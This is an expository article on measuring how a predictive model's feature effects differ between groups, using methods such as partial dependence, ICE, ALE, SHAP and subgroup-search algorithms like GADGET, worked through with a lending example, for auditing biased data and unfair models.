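# Group-specific feature effects as a sign of biased data or unfair models

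## What feature effects are, and when a difference between groups is suspect

A feature effect is the change in a predictive model's output when one of its inputs changes and the others are held fixed or averaged over. Banks, courts and hospitals use predictive models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, reoffend or fall ill. An input's effect can differ between groups. For example, a late payment may raise the predicted risk of default slightly for one group of borrowers and steeply for another. Sometimes this reflects a real difference between the groups, but it can also come from faulty records or from a model that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. A single average effect hides such differences. Statisticians and computer scientists have built methods that expose them, and auditors use these methods to look for biased data and unfair models.

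A *feature* is a piece of information about a person that a model uses as input, such as age, income or number of late payments. The *label* is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict from past cases, and it may differ from the outcome of interest. Courts care about crime, for example, but their records hold arrests and convictions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that Black and white people who commit the same minor offence are often arrested at different rates. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.

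Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default from two features, the number of late payments and membership of group A or group B. The groups are of equal size. The predicted risk is 0.10 plus 0.05 per late payment in group A, and 0.10 plus 0.15 per late payment in group B.

| Late payments | Risk, group A | Risk, group B | Average | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
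| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A late payment adds 0.10 to predicted risk on average, but no borrower's predicted risk rises by that amount. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk of 0.30 or more, it refuses a borrower in group B at the second late payment and a borrower in group A at the fourth.

### Four ways to compute a feature effect

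Write $f$ for the model, $x_j$ for the feature under study, $x_{-j}$ for all the other features, and $n$ for the number of cases in the data. Partial dependence (PD) comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*. To find its value at two late payments, an analyst sets the count to two for every borrower in the data, leaves the rest of each record alone, and averages the predictions:

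$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)$$

The average includes all cases, even those for which the value $v$ is unrealistic. In the loan example, it gives a line that starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.10 with each late payment. Friedman cautioned that the curve is a useful summary only if the feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the values of the other features.

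Individual conditional expectation (ICE) leaves out the averaging. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one curve per case:

$$\mathrm{ICE}_j^{(i)}(v) = f\big(v,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)$$

An ICE curve shows one case without averaging, and the mean of all the ICE curves is the PD curve. For the lender's model, the ICE plot would show two lines spreading apart from 0.10. Goldstein and colleagues used simulated data to show how the average can mislead. Their outcome rises by 5 per unit of one variable when a second variable is zero or more, and falls by 5 per unit when the second variable is negative. They fitted boosted decision trees, a model that adds up many small trees, to 1,000 such cases. The PD curve was nearly flat, as if the variable did not matter, while the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

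Partial dependence has another weakness, which appears when features go together. An analyst who sets the count to ten late payments for everybody also sets it for borrowers with spotless credit histories, and the model then has to predict for people who do not exist. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, designed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this. The analyst cuts the feature's range into intervals with edges $z_0 < z_1 < z_2 < \dots$ and moves each case only from the lower to the upper edge of the interval in which it lies. The changes are then averages within each interval, added up along the range:

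$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_j^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \Big[ f\big(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - f\big(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in interval $k$, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$. Analysts usually then subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero. Each step averages only over cases whose actual values fall in that interval.

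PD and ALE can disagree even for the lender's simple model. Suppose borrowers with one late payment are split evenly between the groups, but 80% of those with two belong to group B. The PD curve still rises by 0.10 per late payment because it averages over the whole population. The ALE curve rises by 0.10 for the first late payment and by 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13 for the second. Neither curve alone shows that the two groups have different slopes.

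SHAP values start from a single prediction and divide it among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. One begins with the average prediction over all cases, reveals the person's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction at its turn. The change depends on the order, so the SHAP value is an average over all possible orders:

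$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for a person when only the features in $S$ are known, which requires another average, over the unknown features. The credits add up exactly to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction.

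Suppose late payments follow the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of one, so that the average prediction is 0.20. A borrower in group B with two late payments has a prediction of 0.40, which is 0.20 above the average, and this difference is divided between the two features. If late payments are considered first, they raise the expected prediction from 0.20 to 0.30, and group membership then raises it to 0.40. If group membership is considered first, it raises the expected prediction from 0.20 to 0.25, and late payments then add 0.15. Averaged over the two orders, late payments contribute 0.125 and group membership contributes 0.075. For a borrower in group A with the same record, the contributions are 0.075 and −0.075.

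The late payments therefore get 0.05 more credit in group B than in group A. The real difference is 0.10, because going from one late payment to two adds 0.15 to the prediction in group B and 0.05 in group A. The SHAP rule assigns the other 0.05 to group membership. An analyst can recover the full difference by computing SHAP values separately within each group. For a straight-line model, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the slope times the distance from the mean, which gives 0.15 in group B and 0.05 in group A.

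Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of credits, only SHAP satisfies three properties they considered desirable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* points out that the proof takes $v(S)$ as given, and that different choices of $v$ lead to different credits. For example, a postcode that the model never reads gets no credit if $v$ treats the features as independent, but it can get credit if $v$ accounts for correlations between them, because knowing the postcode changes what one expects about the borrower's late payments. Anyone who reports a SHAP value for group membership, or for something correlated with it, needs to say which $v$ they used.

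### One interaction, described from two sides

When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the two features *interact*. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define an interaction between $x_j$ and $x_k$ by the condition

$$E\left[\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_k}\right]^2 > 0$$

with differences in place of derivatives where a feature has categories instead of numbers. For smooth functions the order of the two derivatives makes no difference, so the condition is the same from either feature's side. With groups, the symmetry is a matter of rearranging four predictions:

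$$[f(2,B) - f(1,B)] - [f(2,A) - f(1,A)] = [f(2,B) - f(2,A)] - [f(1,B) - f(1,A)]$$

The left side is the difference between what the second late payment adds in each group, 0.15 − 0.05. The right side is the difference between the groups at two late payments minus the difference at one, 0.20 − 0.10. Both equal 0.10. "Late payments count more for group B" and "the group difference grows with late payments" describe the same interaction.

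Published audits describe these differences either as a group disparity that varies with a feature or as a feature effect that varies by group. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes (2026)* uses the first description, reporting that in data on students, the model's estimated group disparities for males were larger at higher levels of the father's education. Equivalently, the effect of the father's education on the prediction depends on the group.

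A group gap, meaning here a difference in average prediction, can exist without an interaction. If group B's risk were 0.10 higher than group A's at every number of late payments, the ICE curves would be parallel and there would be no interaction. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about medicine, where a group at high risk does not necessarily respond differently to treatment.

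Statisticians call an effect *heterogeneous* if it varies between people or subgroups, and *regional* if it is computed within a subgroup. The lender's two slopes are regional effects, which are easy to compute here because the groups are known in advance. Some algorithms can search for subgroups that haven't been identified beforehand.

### Proxies

The lender might delete the group column from its data, but the difference can remain because other features, called *proxies*, may carry the same information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination (2024)* gives the example of a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods, where a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, adds the high school a loan applicant attended, which may track race, and the length of an employee's parental leave, which may track sex.

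Suppose that 90% of group A live in one district, 90% of group B live in another, and late payments follow the same distribution everywhere. A model trained on the same outcomes, with district in place of group, would learn a slope of 0.06 in the first district and 0.14 in the second. The average slope would then be 0.068 for members of group A and 0.132 for members of group B. Nearly two thirds of the original difference remains, even though the model no longer has data on group membership. The interaction is now between late payments and district, and an auditor needs to know each person's group to measure how it affects the groups.

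Including a feature that correlates with a protected attribute is not discriminatory in itself. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a feature's capacity to predict the protected attribute from the model's use of that feature, and generally requires use before calling it proxy discrimination. A district column that does not influence the prediction has only the capacity. The stated reasons for a decision are also not enough to tell whether it is discriminatory. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) describes a case in which the explanation omits the protected attribute, but every real person it applies to is a man.

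### What "should not exist" can mean

Many heterogeneous effects are harmless. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) show in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that the hour of the day affects predicted bicycle rentals differently on working days and days off. People commute on working days, so this difference is not a sign of bias. Saying that a difference *should not exist* is a further claim, and it can mean at least three different things.

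Calling a difference suspect may mean that law or ethics forbids it. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that US courts presume a government decision suspect if it rests explicitly on race or gender. In employment and housing, a practice can be unlawful even without discriminatory intent if it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company's requirement of a high-school diploma for promotion excluded most of its Black employees. Fagan finds no clear legal test for the use of proxies.

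The claim may instead be that nothing in the subject matter would explain the difference. This was also at issue in *Griggs*, where the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A requirement the job needed would have been lawful. In the lender's example, we would need to know why a late payment signals three times as much added risk in group B. One possible reason is that borrowers in group B hold contracts with heavier penalty fees, so one missed payment could more easily lead to another. That would explain the slope and also give a regulator reason to look at the contracts.

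In the remaining, factual sense, a difference is suspect when it contradicts what is known about the world. Friedman and Popescu distinguish the fitted model from the "target function", the true relation between features and outcome, and warn that even a highly accurate model can contain interactions that the true relation lacks. If reliable repayment records showed that defaults rise by 0.10 per late payment in both groups, the model's slopes of 0.05 and 0.15 would be wrong. Evidence can also support a difference between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women typically commit fewer violent crimes in future than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, turned to gender-specific tools for this reason.

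Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A motor insurer that charges men more because men have more accidents has a reason and evidence, but a legislature may still forbid the practice. None of the claims follows from the model's predictions alone. The method in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems (2017)* reflects this by having a "normative judgment oracle" outside the model decide which uses of proxies are inappropriate. One algorithm detects the uses, and a second removes the inappropriate ones. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* stresses that even the choice of groups to compare is a normative question.

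### Biased data, unfair models and three measures of fairness

*Data bias* is a systematic fault in how the features or labels were measured, recorded or selected. Whether a model is unfair depends on how its predictions affect people. Biased data often lead to unfair predictions, in ways that depend on the fault, but either can occur without the other. If a clerical error drops a random tenth of the late payments from the files of both groups, the data are biased but neither group is worse off relative to the other. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, can be unfair even when the data are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its risk scores on neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. Even if every entry in its files is correct, the bank turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

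Researchers often judge a model's behaviour by comparing groups on one of three measures:

- *Demographic parity*: the same share of each group receives a given decision.
- *Equal error rates*: false positives and false negatives are equally common in each group, among the people who could suffer them.
- *Calibration*: among people with the same predicted risk, the outcome occurs equally often in each group.

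None of the three criteria refers to the effect of a feature, and a model can satisfy some of them with very unequal slopes. For example, the lender's model could keep its slopes but have different starting points, so that the predicted risk is 0.15 plus 0.05 per late payment in group A and 0.05 plus 0.15 per late payment in group B. If half of each group has no late payments and the other half has two, the predictions are 0.15 and 0.25 in group A and 0.05 and 0.35 in group B, with a mean of 0.20 in both. A lender that refuses loans at a predicted risk of 0.20 or above turns away half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. The model is also calibrated if its predictions match the true default rates.

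The error rates still differ. Among borrowers who would have repaid, the lender refuses 47% in group A and 41% in group B. Among those who would have defaulted, it approves 37.5% in group A and 12.5% in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect accurate prediction to produce such differences wherever the true distribution of risk varies between groups. In their view, equalizing the error rates often means classifying some low-risk people as high-risk, and some high-risk people as low-risk, according to their group.

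## Finding the subgroups in which a feature works differently

The lender's analyst knew in advance which two groups to compare, but a model with fifty features has very many possible subgroups. A feature may work differently for people of a certain age, in a certain district, or with a combination of traits that nobody thought to check. Automatic methods for finding such subgroups first measure how much a feature's effect varies from person to person, then look for simple rules, such as "older than 32", that separate people with one kind of effect from people with another.

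### The spread of ICE curves

ICE curves are parallel if the feature has the same effect on everybody, but they may lie at different heights because people differ in their other features. To remove these differences in height, an analyst subtracts each curve's mean from that curve. The distances between the centred curves and their average then measure how much the effect varies.

For the lender's model, with half of the borrowers in each group, the calculation looks like this:

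| Late payments | Centred curve, group A | Centred curve, group B | Average curve | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.075 | −0.225 | −0.150 | 0.005625 |
| 1 | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.050 | 0.000625 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.000625 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0.005625 |

The squared distances are the same for both groups and add up to 0.0125 per borrower. This total would not change if the predicted risk in group B were 0.10 higher at every number of late payments, because the centred curves would stay the same. Nor would it change if each late payment added another 0.02 to the risk in both groups. The total changes only if the difference between the slopes changes.

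The same cancellation happens in larger models. A feature's effect consists of a *main effect*, which is the same for everyone, and of interactions, which depend on the person's other features. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2$, where each feature has a mean of zero. The ICE curve of $x_1$ for case $i$ goes through two subtractions:

$$x_1 + x_2^{(i)} + x_3^{(i)} + x_1x_2^{(i)} \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; x_1 + x_1x_2^{(i)} \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; x_1x_2^{(i)}$$

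Centring the curve removes the main effects of $x_2$ and $x_3$, and subtracting the average curve removes the main effect of $x_1$, leaving only the interaction. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this works for any number of features, and also for the local slopes behind an ALE curve and for SHAP values.

*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) adds the spread to an ALE plot by drawing the standard deviation of the local slopes as a band around the average curve. It reuses an example from Goldstein and colleagues in which a second variable determines whether the slope of the first is 5 or −5. The first variable's average effect is zero, but the standard deviation is 5, so the band shows that the variable affects the prediction. The plot for the second variable shows no effect and no spread, because the prediction is flat on both sides of the point where the slope switches. An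 auditor who looked only at that plot would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the second variable.

### The H-statistic

An older measure, the H-statistic, comes from Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It compares the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate PD curves, all centred to a mean of zero:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}\big(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)}\big) - \mathrm{PD}_j\big(x_j^{(i)}\big) - \mathrm{PD}_k\big(x_k^{(i)}\big)\Big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{PD}_{jk}^2\big(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)}\big)}$$

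The result is the share of the joint effect's variance that two separate curves cannot reproduce, and it is zero if the features do not interact. Another version measures whether a feature interacts with any other feature, and a third measures whether three features interact jointly. Friedman and Popescu tried all three on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 variables, only eight of which influenced the outcome. The general version identified the five variables that took part in interactions. The pairwise and three-way versions then showed that three of these variables interacted jointly and that the other two interacted with each other.

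Nobody has established what counts as a high value, however. In the lender's model, a late payment counts three times as much in group B as in group A, yet $H^2$ is only about 0.15 on a scale from zero to one if the borrowers in both groups are spread evenly over zero to three late payments. In simulations by Herbinger and colleagues, even a feature that had no influence on the outcome got values above zero. Friedman and Popescu propose generating artificial data without interactions and refitting the model to them several times to see what values of $H$ arise by chance. This can show that an interaction is stronger than chance would produce, but not whether it is strong enough to matter.

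The H-statistic also depends on the main effects, because its denominator includes them. Suppose the lender's model gave group B a starting risk of 0.40 instead of 0.10 and kept both slopes. $H^2$ would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, although late payments would still count three times as much in group B. This is a serious drawback in an audit, because a large overall gap between two groups makes the interaction look weaker. The spread of the centred ICE curves would remain 0.0125 per borrower.

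Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, proved this dependence and showed by simulation how it can distort a ranking. When they gave one feature an interaction twice as strong as another's and made the main effects small, the H-statistic was close to 1 for both features.

### How GADGET searches for subgroups

A large spread shows that a feature's effect varies between cases, but not which subgroups differ. Herbinger and colleagues designed an algorithm called GADGET ("generalized additive decomposition of global effects") to find these subgroups. It grows a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that divides the cases into smaller and smaller regions. GADGET chooses the questions so that the features have similar effects within each region, whereas an ordinary decision tree groups cases with similar outcomes.

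1. The analyst chooses the features of interest, a set $S$, and the features that the tree may split on, a set $Z$. The two sets may overlap.
2. For every case and every feature in $S$, the algorithm computes the local effect. This is a centred ICE curve, a local slope as in ALE, or a SHAP value.
3. It tries every feature in $Z$ and every possible threshold. Each trial divides the cases into two parts, and the algorithm measures the spread within each part around that part's own average.
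4. It keeps the split that leaves the smallest total spread.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 inside each part until it meets a stopping rule.

The spread of feature $j$ within a region $A$ is a sum over the cases in the region and over a grid of feature values $v_1, \dots, v_m$:

$$R_j(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\;\sum_{i \in A}\Big[h_j^{(i)}(v_k) - \bar h_{j,A}(v_k)\Big]^2$$

Here $h_j^{(i)}$ is the local effect for case $i$, and $\bar h_{j,A}$ is the average local effect in the region. Step 4 chooses the feature and threshold that minimize

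$$\sum_{j \in S}\Big[R_j(A_{\text{left}}) + R_j(A_{\text{right}})\Big]$$

When the tree is complete, the share of the original spread that it has removed is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{final regions } A}\,\sum_{j \in S} R_j(A)}{\sum_{j \in S} R_j(\text{all cases})}$$

Suppose the lender has 1,000 borrowers, so that the total spread for late payments is 12.5. The file also records each borrower's district, and 90% of each group lives in its own district. A split on district leaves a spread of 4.5, because each half still contains some borrowers from the other group. A split on group leaves no spread, so the algorithm chooses group and stops after that one split.

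The analyst chooses when to stop splitting. Herbinger and colleagues limit the depth of the tree, require a minimum number of cases per region (40 in most of their simulations), and require each split to reduce the spread by at least a fixed fraction of the previous split's reduction. They prove that enough splits will remove all of the spread, provided that $Z$ contains every feature that interacts with those in $S$. Few analysts would want that many splits, since a tree with fifty regions is about as hard to read as a plot with a thousand curves.

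Their real-data example is the bicycle-rental model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts hourly rentals in 2011 and 2012 from ten features. A significance test first selected two interacting features, the hour and whether it was a working day. GADGET then split the data once, by working day, which removed 88% of the spread. The average curve for the hour had blended two opposite patterns. On working days, rentals peak in the rush hours and drop around midday, while on days off they are highest in the middle of the day.

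Herbinger and colleagues repeated the search with temperature added to both sets. The search made the same first split, then split the working days by temperature. The second split reduced the remaining spread for the hour by a further 15%, but temperature's own spread fell by only 3% over the whole tree. An interaction between two features is symmetric by definition, but a split on one of them can explain much of the other's variation and little of its own. Analysts who leave a feature out of $Z$ because its own curves look uniform may therefore miss a subgroup.

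### One tree per feature or one tree for all

Before GADGET, *VINE* (Britton, 2019) clustered ICE curves with similar slopes and then looked for a rule to describe each cluster. Because the clustering comes first, the analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and a cluster of similar curves need not correspond to any simple description of the people in it. When Herbinger and colleagues tested VINE on simulated data, two clusters gave a sensible division, but with five, the merged result still mixed curves of quite different shapes.

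Their own method, REPID, avoids this by considering only groups that a simple rule can describe. It uses the same measure of spread and the same kind of tree as GADGET, but it works only with ICE and PD curves and grows a separate tree for each feature. They applied it to a random forest that predicts which Titanic passengers survived. For the effect of age, splits on sex accounted for 28% of the spread, passenger class for 17%, fare for 13% and port of embarkation for 6%, or 64% in total. The predicted chance of survival drops steeply between birth and the age of 20 to 30 for men in the middle and lower classes, but is high at every age for women in the upper and middle classes. Over a third of the spread remained, so even these regional curves are rough summaries.

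The REPID paper also suggests that if a model performs well and a feature's influence differs strongly between subgroups when it should not, the data may be biased. Some differences are real, however. Women and children had priority in the Titanic's lifeboats, so the difference between the curves for men and women reflects a historical fact that the model has learned correctly.

Separate trees are precise but hard to compare. The subgroups for income may be unrelated to those for late payments, so an auditor who wants to know how a model treats one set of people has to combine them. GADGET's shared tree gives one set of subgroups for all the features in $S$, but it also splits the effects of features that do not need it. In the bicycle data, humidity interacts with no other feature, but in a shared tree with the hour it gets one curve for working days and another for days off, because the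 hour's effect differs between them.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for regions in which two chosen explanation methods agree. Such methods often disagree about the same model, which the researchers attribute to differences in how they handle interactions and correlated features. In the lender's example, a borrower in group B has two late payments, and the population average is one. Measured from that average, late payments contribute 0.10 to the borrower's risk according to the PD curve, 0.125 according to the SHAP value and 0.15 according to the borrower's own centred ICE curve. Within group B, all three figures are 0.15.

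If an analyst wants ICE and PD curves to agree, GRANITE minimizes the same spread as REPID and GADGET, and the GRANITE paper shows that both are special cases of its method. On the bicycle data, with a boosted-tree model, one level of splits reduced the disagreement to 30% of its original size, two levels to 12% and three levels to 4%. Results for a neural network and a random forest were within a few percentage points of these.

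GRANITE can also keep interactions between two features and remove only more complicated ones. It then splits the data only once, on working day, and shows the joint effect of hour and temperature as a surface in each of the two subgroups. This helps where effects change gradually. If the effect of late payments grew steadily with age, for example, a tree would have to cut age into many narrow bands, each with a slightly different curve. The authors list such gradual changes as a limitation of their method.

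### A model made of regional curves

REPID, GADGET and GRANITE explain a model that already exists. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes using regional curves as the model itself. The authors call it a conditionally additive local model, or CALM. It predicts by adding up one curve per feature, and each feature may have several curves to choose from:

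$$\hat y(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j^{\,(r_j)}(x_j)$$

The region $r_j$ depends on the person's other features. For late payments, the rule might be "use the steep curve if the borrower lives in the second district". To build a CALM, the method first trains a model of boosted trees, then grows a separate tree for each feature with a large spread, much as REPID does. It keeps only the trees that bring the sum of curves noticeably closer to the original model and then fits the curves to the data.

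In tests on 24 data sets, CALM was more accurate than a generalized additive model, which has exactly one curve per feature, on 11 and level with it on the other 13. An extended version of the generalized additive model adds surfaces for pairs of features. CALM was more accurate than this version on one data set, level on 12 and less accurate on 11. CALM is easier to read, however, because it adds only about eight curves to the generalized additive model, while the extended version adds around 15 surfaces.

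The regions were fairly stable. The authors refitted each model on five different subsets, each containing 80% of the data. For 77% of the features, all five versions agreed on whether to split the feature at all, and for 71% they agreed on the complete tree. These shares include features that no version split, which makes agreement easier to reach.

In an online study, 25 people with varying experience of machine learning answered questions about the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% right with the main curve and heat maps of the extended model. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert got 65% right with CALM and 31% with the extended model. The study did not balance the order in which people saw the two kinds of plot or the data behind them, so practice may account for part of the difference. Even with CALM's curves,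 participants got nearly half the answers wrong on a familiar subject with nothing at stake, so an auditor who reads unfamiliar curves about credit risk probably needs the numbers next to the plot.

The software package Effector, described by Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *Effector*, provides such numbers. It is free, runs in the programming language Python and works with any model for tabular data. It offers PD curves, a version of PD that plots slopes, ALE, RHALE and SHAP, each for the whole population and for automatically found regions. Three scores accompany the plots:

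- *Importance* measures how far a feature's average curve moves the prediction.
- *Heterogeneity* measures how far individual curves depart from that average.
- *Explained variance* measures how much of the model's behaviour the displayed curves reproduce.

In the paper's example, a neural network predicts bicycle rentals, and the hour has an importance score of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity score of 96. One curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the model's predictions, compared with 90.2% when the regional curves that Effector accepts are used. Nearly all of the gain comes from splitting the hour. Effector rejects a split of the year because the curves for the hour already show the same interaction. The paper's July 2026 check of nine other libraries found none that reported a heterogeneity score or an explained-variance score, and only one that could compute regional effect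 curves automatically.

### Effects that appear only where several attributes combine

A feature may affect a model's predictions differently only for people who share several attributes. Suppose a late payment adds 0.15 to the predicted risk for women under 30 in group B and 0.05 for everybody else. If these women make up a quarter of group B, the average effect is 0.075 in group B and 0.05 in group A. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of 0.025, which is a quarter of the 0.10 difference between these women and everybody else.

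Herbinger and colleagues tested whether GADGET can find such nested subgroups. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the slope of one feature depends on up to three others. One feature splits the cases into two halves, a different feature splits each half, and one of the resulting parts splits again. This gives five regions with slopes between −5 and 4. They repeated the experiment 30 times with two kinds of model. Every version of the search found the first split in every run. The table shows how often each version also made the second-level splits, with a range where the rates differed between the two halves.

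| Local effects used in the search | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | 93% | 80–90% |
| ICE and PD | 90% | 63–73% |
| SHAP, recalculated after each split | 87% | 73–90% |
| SHAP, calculated once | 10% | 3–13% |

The last row comes out as it does because SHAP divides the credit for an interaction equally among the features involved, so a feature receives half of a two-way interaction, a third of a three-way interaction and a quarter of a four-way interaction. The search squares these amounts, so a pure four-way interaction adds only a sixteenth as much to the spread as it would with ICE curves, and the search tends to stop before reaching it. Recalculating the SHAP values inside each region solves the problem, because everyone in the region shares the first attribute and the interaction involves one feature fewer. But SHAP values take a long time to compute, so an analyst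 in a hurry might skip this step. With the young women in group B, such an analyst might well find the split on group, stop there and report the difference of 0.025.

Methods that consider only pairs of features have a similar limitation. In the CALM paper's simulation, the shape of one feature's effect on the outcome depends on the signs of two others. A model with pairwise surfaces explained 71% of the variance, while CALM, whose rules can combine two conditions, explained 99%.

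The nested structure of Herbinger and colleagues' simulation also suits a search that looks only one step ahead. Such a search would fail if a late payment added 0.15 for men in group A and women in group B, and 0.05 for women in group A and men in group B, with equal numbers in all four combinations. Splitting on either group or sex would leave two halves, each as mixed as the whole. Neither split would reduce the spread, so the algorithm would stop before making one. Comparing the groups one attribute at a time would fail for the same reason, since the average slope would be 0.10 for men, for women, for group A and for group B. An auditor would have to compare all four combinations.

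The search is also less likely to isolate small groups. If a share $q$ of the cases has a slope that differs from everyone else's by $d$, the spread is proportional to $q(1-q)d^2$. A difference of 0.10 that affects one borrower in fifty gives $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.10^2 = 0.000196$. A difference of only 0.03 between two halves of the population gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.03^2 = 0.000225$. The search would make the second split first, even if it separated large loans from small ones and harmed nobody. This ranking is poor for fairness, because the seriousness of a harm does not depend on how much it contributes to the total variance. In a file of 1,000 borrowers, the smaller group would also have only 20 members, so the algorithm could never isolate it with a minimum region size of 40.

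### Searching for subgroups or naming them first

The simplest alternative to a search is to draw one average curve for each protected group and compare them. This amounts to a single split that the analyst chose in advance. It answers the question a regulator is most likely to ask, and it works for small groups if they contain enough cases for a reliable curve. It cannot reveal a subgroup the analyst did not think of, and it averages over everybody within each protected group, as the example of the young women shows.

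A search picks the split that best separates the model's behaviour, whether or not the attribute is protected. In the bicycle data, it separated working days from days off. On recidivism data, GADGET split on age and the number of prior crimes, although ethnicity and gender were also available. So even if the tree does not split on a protected attribute, the model may still treat protected groups differently.

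Proxies make this more likely. In the lender's model that uses district in place of group, splitting on district removes all of the spread. Splitting on group would remove only 64%, because a tenth of each group lives in the other district. The search therefore reports a difference between districts, and the auditor still has to work out what it means for the two groups.

An auditor can combine the two approaches. GADGET lets the user choose which features the tree may split on, so the auditor can restrict $Z$ to the protected attributes that the model uses. The search then looks for the combinations of, say, sex, age and ethnicity that differ most in a feature's effect. Alternatively, the auditor can leave the search unrestricted and compare the protected groups within each region it finds.

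Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, start with two groups and search for the part of the population in which the groups' outcomes differ most. Their algorithm, DiffSub, looks for a rule that describes people from both groups. It scores a rule higher when the two groups' outcomes differ strongly within the subgroup, the subgroup covers a substantial part of both groups, and the remaining features explain as little as possible of the outcome inside it. In wage data, one subgroup they describe is people aged 45 to 70 with a medium level of education. The subgroup's overall wages resemble those of the general population, so an ordinary search for unusual subgroups would miss it, but men's and women's wages differ markedly within it.

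DiffSub can also search for subgroups in which the difference is smallest. In the authors' heart-disease data, men have a much higher rate of illness than women overall, but the two rates are similar among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate. Because DiffSub compares outcomes rather than slopes, it would flag a subgroup in which one group's risk is higher by a constant amount, a difference that GADGET ignores by design. DiffSub could miss a difference in slopes if the two groups had the same distribution of predicted risk, unless its rule also restricted the range of the feature in question.

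## Checking that a difference is real and not an artefact

A steeper curve for one subgroup may be an artefact of the scale of the predictions, correlated features, chance, or the choice of one model among several that predict equally well. Each possibility needs a different check.

### Probabilities and log-odds

Many models of yes-or-no outcomes add up contributions on a scale other than probability. Logistic regression, the most common of these, uses the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then converts the total back into a probability. The conversion keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, but it also means that the same change in log-odds changes the probability less near 0 or 1 than near the middle.

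Suppose a lender uses a logistic model with no interaction terms, in which one late payment adds one unit of log-odds for everyone. Group A starts from a risk of 0.05 and group B from 0.50.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no late payment | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Risk with one late payment | 0.125 | 0.73 |
| Increase in risk | 0.075 | 0.23 |
| Risk multiplied by | 2.5 | 1.46 |
| Increase in log-odds | 1 | 1 |

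On the log-odds scale, a late payment has the same effect in both groups, but it adds three times as much risk in group B and multiplies the risk by more in group A. ICE curves of the predicted probability would spread apart, and GADGET could split the borrowers by group. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same contrast for a neural network: a weighted sum of features contains no interaction, but passing it through a curved activation function creates one.

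Switching from probabilities to log-odds can also create a difference between the groups. If a late payment added 0.10 to the risk in both groups, the log-odds would rise by 1.21 in group A but only 0.41 in group B.

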